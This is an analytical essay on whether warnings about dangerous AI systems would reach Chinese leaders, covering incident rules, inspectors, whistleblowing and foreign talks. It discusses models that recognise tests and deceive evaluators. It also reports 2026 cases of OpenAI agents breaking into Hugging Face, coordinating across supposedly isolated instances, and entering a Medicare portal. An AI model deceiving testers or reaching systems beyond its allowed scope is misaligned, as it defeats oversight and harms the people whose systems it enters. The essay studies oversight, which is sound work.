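A third version of the framework followed in September 2026, and Concordia AI reported that month that the regulator itself had raised the risks of losing control of AI and of AI's use in biology. That makes these risks easier to write about in internal reports. But official attention has been uneven. According to *AI Safety in China*, an earlier central government white paper raised AI-driven risks in connection with chemicals but not in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues.

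China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress notes that it raises fines and adds an article on AI. The article commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of safety risks and to more data and computing power, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, found no new legal duties in the article and called it a signal of continued attention.

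Incident reporting has firmer deadlines. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes how regulators have clarified who must report cyber incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules suit an attack or a breakdown that has already harmed a network. If a model deceives its testers inside a laboratory and nothing breaks, the engineers may reasonably conclude they have no incident to report. TC260's guide to grading and handling AI emergencies could fill this gap, but it mentions frontier risks only briefly.

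The rules do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for the most advanced systems, according to Zhang Linghan, a lawyer who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes her as saying that they depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". The people who build a model are therefore also mainly responsible for reporting its dangers, just as Soviet factory directors were responsible for reporting their own output.

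### Experts and foreign talks

Experts can sometimes speak to the leaders directly. The Politburo holds study sessions where an outside academic or official leads a discussion, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, records one on AI on 25 April 2025. There Xi called for innovation and self-reliance, and also for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency plans. But the leadership chooses the subject and speaker of these sessions, and a scientist is unlikely to use a lecture on national strategy to report that a particular laboratory's model is out of control.

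Some of these scientists, worried about catastrophic risks, took the initiative in building China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, though the government still puts growth ahead of safety (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025). A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a more sceptical view, that academic debate has little influence on policy.

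Concordia also publishes some tests of advanced models. In July 2026 it launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is the closest thing to outside scrutiny on the Chinese side, but Concordia depends on the state's tolerance and can test only models it can access.

The newest channel is between governments. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, both sides announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, in statements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits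 Times, 2026).

Who attends the talks will matter. Beijing often sent diplomats without technical knowledge to earlier ones, according to Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). She thought they had come mainly to gather information about the United States. Such diplomats could pass on a warning from Beijing but would not help Beijing discover the danger.

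### The case for substitution

A defender of internal channels could argue that Chinese leaders do not need newspapers to warn them of a dangerous AI program. The leaders want to survive, and a system beyond human control would threaten them too. They can send people into any laboratory and order any program to stop, so on this view they will find a serious danger and remove it.

Chinese leaders' public statements give the premise about survival some support. In 2025 Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, China's top science official, compared AI to a car that nobody can accelerate confidently without control of the brakes (*AI Safety in China*). In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of humanity "losing control", according to an automatically generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to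 steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump in November that AI must always remain under human control.

But a leader can want to survive and still not know what to do. Suppose he thinks that stopping a program would let the United States get ahead and give him a 3% chance of losing power. He will carry on if his advisers put the danger from the model at 0.15%, but he should stop if they put it at 7%. Both estimates come from the same clean test, so his instinct for survival helps him only if someone tells him that the model may have recognised the test.

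No Chinese director could refuse an inspector sent by the Politburo, whereas an American official might need a warrant, a contract or the company's goodwill to get in. But the inspector still has to know which laboratory to visit and what to ask there. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, officials with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and the people who know most about testing models often lack authority.

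The power to stop a program is probably the strongest part of the case. The Politburo could end the Siberian river project in a single decision, and Chinese regulators halted Ant's share sale almost overnight. American arrangements for testing advanced models are voluntary, and agencies dispute them. If a Chinese leader believed a warning, he could act on it faster than an American president who had to persuade companies, courts and Congress. Stopping a program would be harder once the army depended on the system or other laboratories had copies.

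So the premises mostly concern whether the leader would believe a warning and act on it. For a warning to reach the leader, engineers must first notice the danger, write it down and get it past their superiors, and the leader's wish to survive gives them no reason to do so.

### The case against

AI is close to being Xi's own policy. He led the Politburo's study session on it and in July 2026 attended the country's main AI conference for the first time. Since he has also asked for safety, an engineer can criticise a careless company and still sound loyal. It would be harder to say that a program Xi had personally approved should stop even though everyone in it had followed the rules. That looks more like criticising Mao's policy at Lushan than like reporting a hidden mine accident.

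Inspectors without technical training add little to what the engineers are willing to tell them. If six channels all learn about a model from the same test report, the leader still has only one source of information about it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the staff recognise the danger and put it in writing and, independently, a 30% chance that the subject is off limits to everyone who might report it. Then the leader's chance of hearing about the danger cannot exceed 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, however many inspectors he sends.

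Secrecy lowers both of those figures. It keeps engineers from comparing faults with colleagues elsewhere, as it did in the Soviet institutes, and it makes a warning look like a leak to a security officer. In a compartmented project, it also lets the director decide who may know that something went wrong.

Drexel and Kelley (2023) made an early version of this case in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They began with Chernobyl and argued that the danger of AI accidents was most severe in China, because the government was rushing to lead in AI by 2030 and handled crises badly. They also described "disaster amnesia", in which censors remove accidents from public memory before anyone learns from them. Their examples included the 2011 high-speed train collision near Wenzhou, after which workers buried part of the wreckage, and the spread of HIV through blood selling in the 1990s, which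 local officials hid for years. They wrote that many of those officials were later promoted.

They also cited a 2022 survey in which nearly 80% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. This is weaker evidence, because public optimism is a poor guide to how cautious the few hundred people who train the largest models are.

Drexel and Kelley expected sceptics to reply that China regulates AI more than America does and lags behind in the riskiest systems. They answered that many of the rules serve to keep companies obedient and that Chinese developers could copy foreign models and strip out their safeguards. Liu and colleagues' refusal experiments fit the point about obedience fairly well.

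Other researchers give a more favourable picture, though they don't answer the article directly. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study found that Chinese discussion of AI safety had changed significantly over the previous two years, and the frameworks of 2025 and 2026 continued the change. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, the pair said that relatively few Chinese voices were warning about AI and doubted their influence. Since then, a premier and a general secretary have also given warnings. This is better evidence against the claim that China ignores the danger than against the claim that bad news doesn't reach leaders, because a leader can sincerely ask for warnings and still not get them.

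The known accidents do not support the ranking of countries either. The two 2026 cases described below came from an American company, but Americans disclosed them, and a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory might have stayed secret. A count of known accidents therefore cannot show which country is safer.

### Secret programs in democracies

A hidden Chinese laboratory is fairer to compare with a secret American program, which would also escape the press, than with an American company that journalists write about every day. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the US atomic project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them. Most Americans learned about the injections from an Albuquerque newspaper in 1993, far too late to help the patients.

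Democracies can give people whom the leader did not choose access to secret programs. In the United States, members of the opposition sit on the congressional committees that oversee intelligence, and an inspector general can report to those committees as well as to the head of his agency. These overseers may lack technical knowledge, and officials can mislead them, but not all of them would lose their jobs for embarrassing the president. A reporter who hears about a program from one of its staff can also publish the story, at some legal risk.

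Democratic leaders can also become attached to AI. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An American official who warned that a classified program was unsafe would be contradicting the president's known opinion, though she could resign and repeat the warning in general terms without much fear of prison.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that neither democracies nor the strictest authoritarian states can hold advanced AI to account, because autonomous systems are not legal persons, do not respond to sanctions and are becoming part of the governments that should control them. This is a good reason not to assume that the press would solve the problem. But the argument is conceptual, and for now investigators can trace a system to the company that runs it.

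### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, although it had run the test and had far better access to the records.

The victim noticed the attack first because it had systems to defend and did not need to know anything about the test. It could also publish without asking OpenAI or the government. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR could hardly have established this without OpenAI's cooperation, so its investigation was not fully independent,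 but readers did not have to rely entirely on the company's account.

The other case is less encouraging for believers in openness. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it told the Australian government in September. The delays came at two of the five steps, noticing the problem and passing on the warning. A free press and an elected government did not prevent them, and Australia apparently depended on OpenAI to report the access.

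In both cases, OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents had done, even though its engineers had no dictator to fear and the company was probably watching the agents more closely than a ministry could. Even when people report frankly, an internal channel can fail because they don't notice the problem, which makes the table's last row more important than it may look.

Suppose a secret Chinese military AI system broke into a hospital network in Wuhan. The hospital would have to tell the regulator within hours, but once investigators traced the break-in to the military, officials could classify the matter and tell the hospital to keep quiet. If the system broke into a hospital in Sydney, the hospital's managers could publish whatever they found. But the Australian government might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and Beijing might deny everything because its officials did not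 yet know what had happened. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be most useful in this situation, provided someone in Beijing could get a truthful answer from the people running the project.

### Possible repairs

Protected reporting would help at the third step, when an engineer has written down a fault and her superior will not pass it up. In 2019 the State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations and major hidden risks, so Drexel and Kelley slightly overstated the problem when they told Webster that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protections. But promised protection would do little for her if the people who decide whether she leaked a secret work for the project she reported. A better design would let her send the same test results to two offices in different hierarchies and make it an offence to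 ask who sent them. It would also need people who can recognise a bad report, because large rewards for evidence as uncertain as a suspicious test result will attract false alarms.

Inspectors also need careers that do not depend on the project's success. The government could appoint them for long fixed terms, bar them from later jobs in the laboratories they examine, and choose people who can read the code. These measures would probably protect inspectors well from pressure by a company or a single ministry. But Stalin's inspectors and the military representatives show that such independence does not extend to officials above the ministry, and an employment contract cannot protect an inspector from the man who heads the party, the state and the army.

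Rival test teams would help with misleading results. Beria had different scientists repeat the important calculations, and a modern leader could pay two teams to look for dangerous behaviour in the same model. In the earlier example, if an unsafe model has an independent 30% chance of recognising each team's tests, a second clean result lowers the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from about 7% to 2%. The second team has to use different methods, because repeating the first team's tests would leave the estimate unchanged. The teams should also earn more for a documented fault than for a clean result. *Ahead of Beijing*, by researchers at IST, an American security institute, proposes adapting the methods intelligence agencies use to watch for early indicators so that they can warn of loss of control. This would at least give both teams a list of signs agreed on before the pressure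 began.

Automatic logs make it harder to leave out information. A system could send a record of every command and connection to a separate agency as it happens, so that neither the director nor the model could edit it afterwards. China's pollution monitoring improved when officials lost control of the readings. But logs also have to be checked in time. METR could count the Hugging Face agents' messages from existing records, but those records had not alerted OpenAI in time. Someone has to read the logs or build software that finds the few important lines, and a military project would insist that the reader belong to the military.

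Independent evaluators outside government would be most useful for checking companies. Participants in the AI meetings of summer 2026 generally agreed that the world needs such evaluators in addition to official safety institutes, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. A government could license them to test unreleased models and guarantee in advance their right to publish. China would give up a good deal of control by doing this, and neither country is likely to let the evaluators into a weapons laboratory.

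That leaves foreign governments, whose inspectors no Chinese or American leader can fire. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, and working out what each can do is harder still. Large data centres are easier to find because of their buildings and power lines, so two governments could perhaps agree to declare theirs and allow checks on their use, though each would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing its technology. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety.

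Under the agreed incident channel, each government decides what to report, so it has to disclose much less than it would under verification. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times. Days earlier, Washington had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, which gives Beijing one more reason to keep its most important laboratories hidden.
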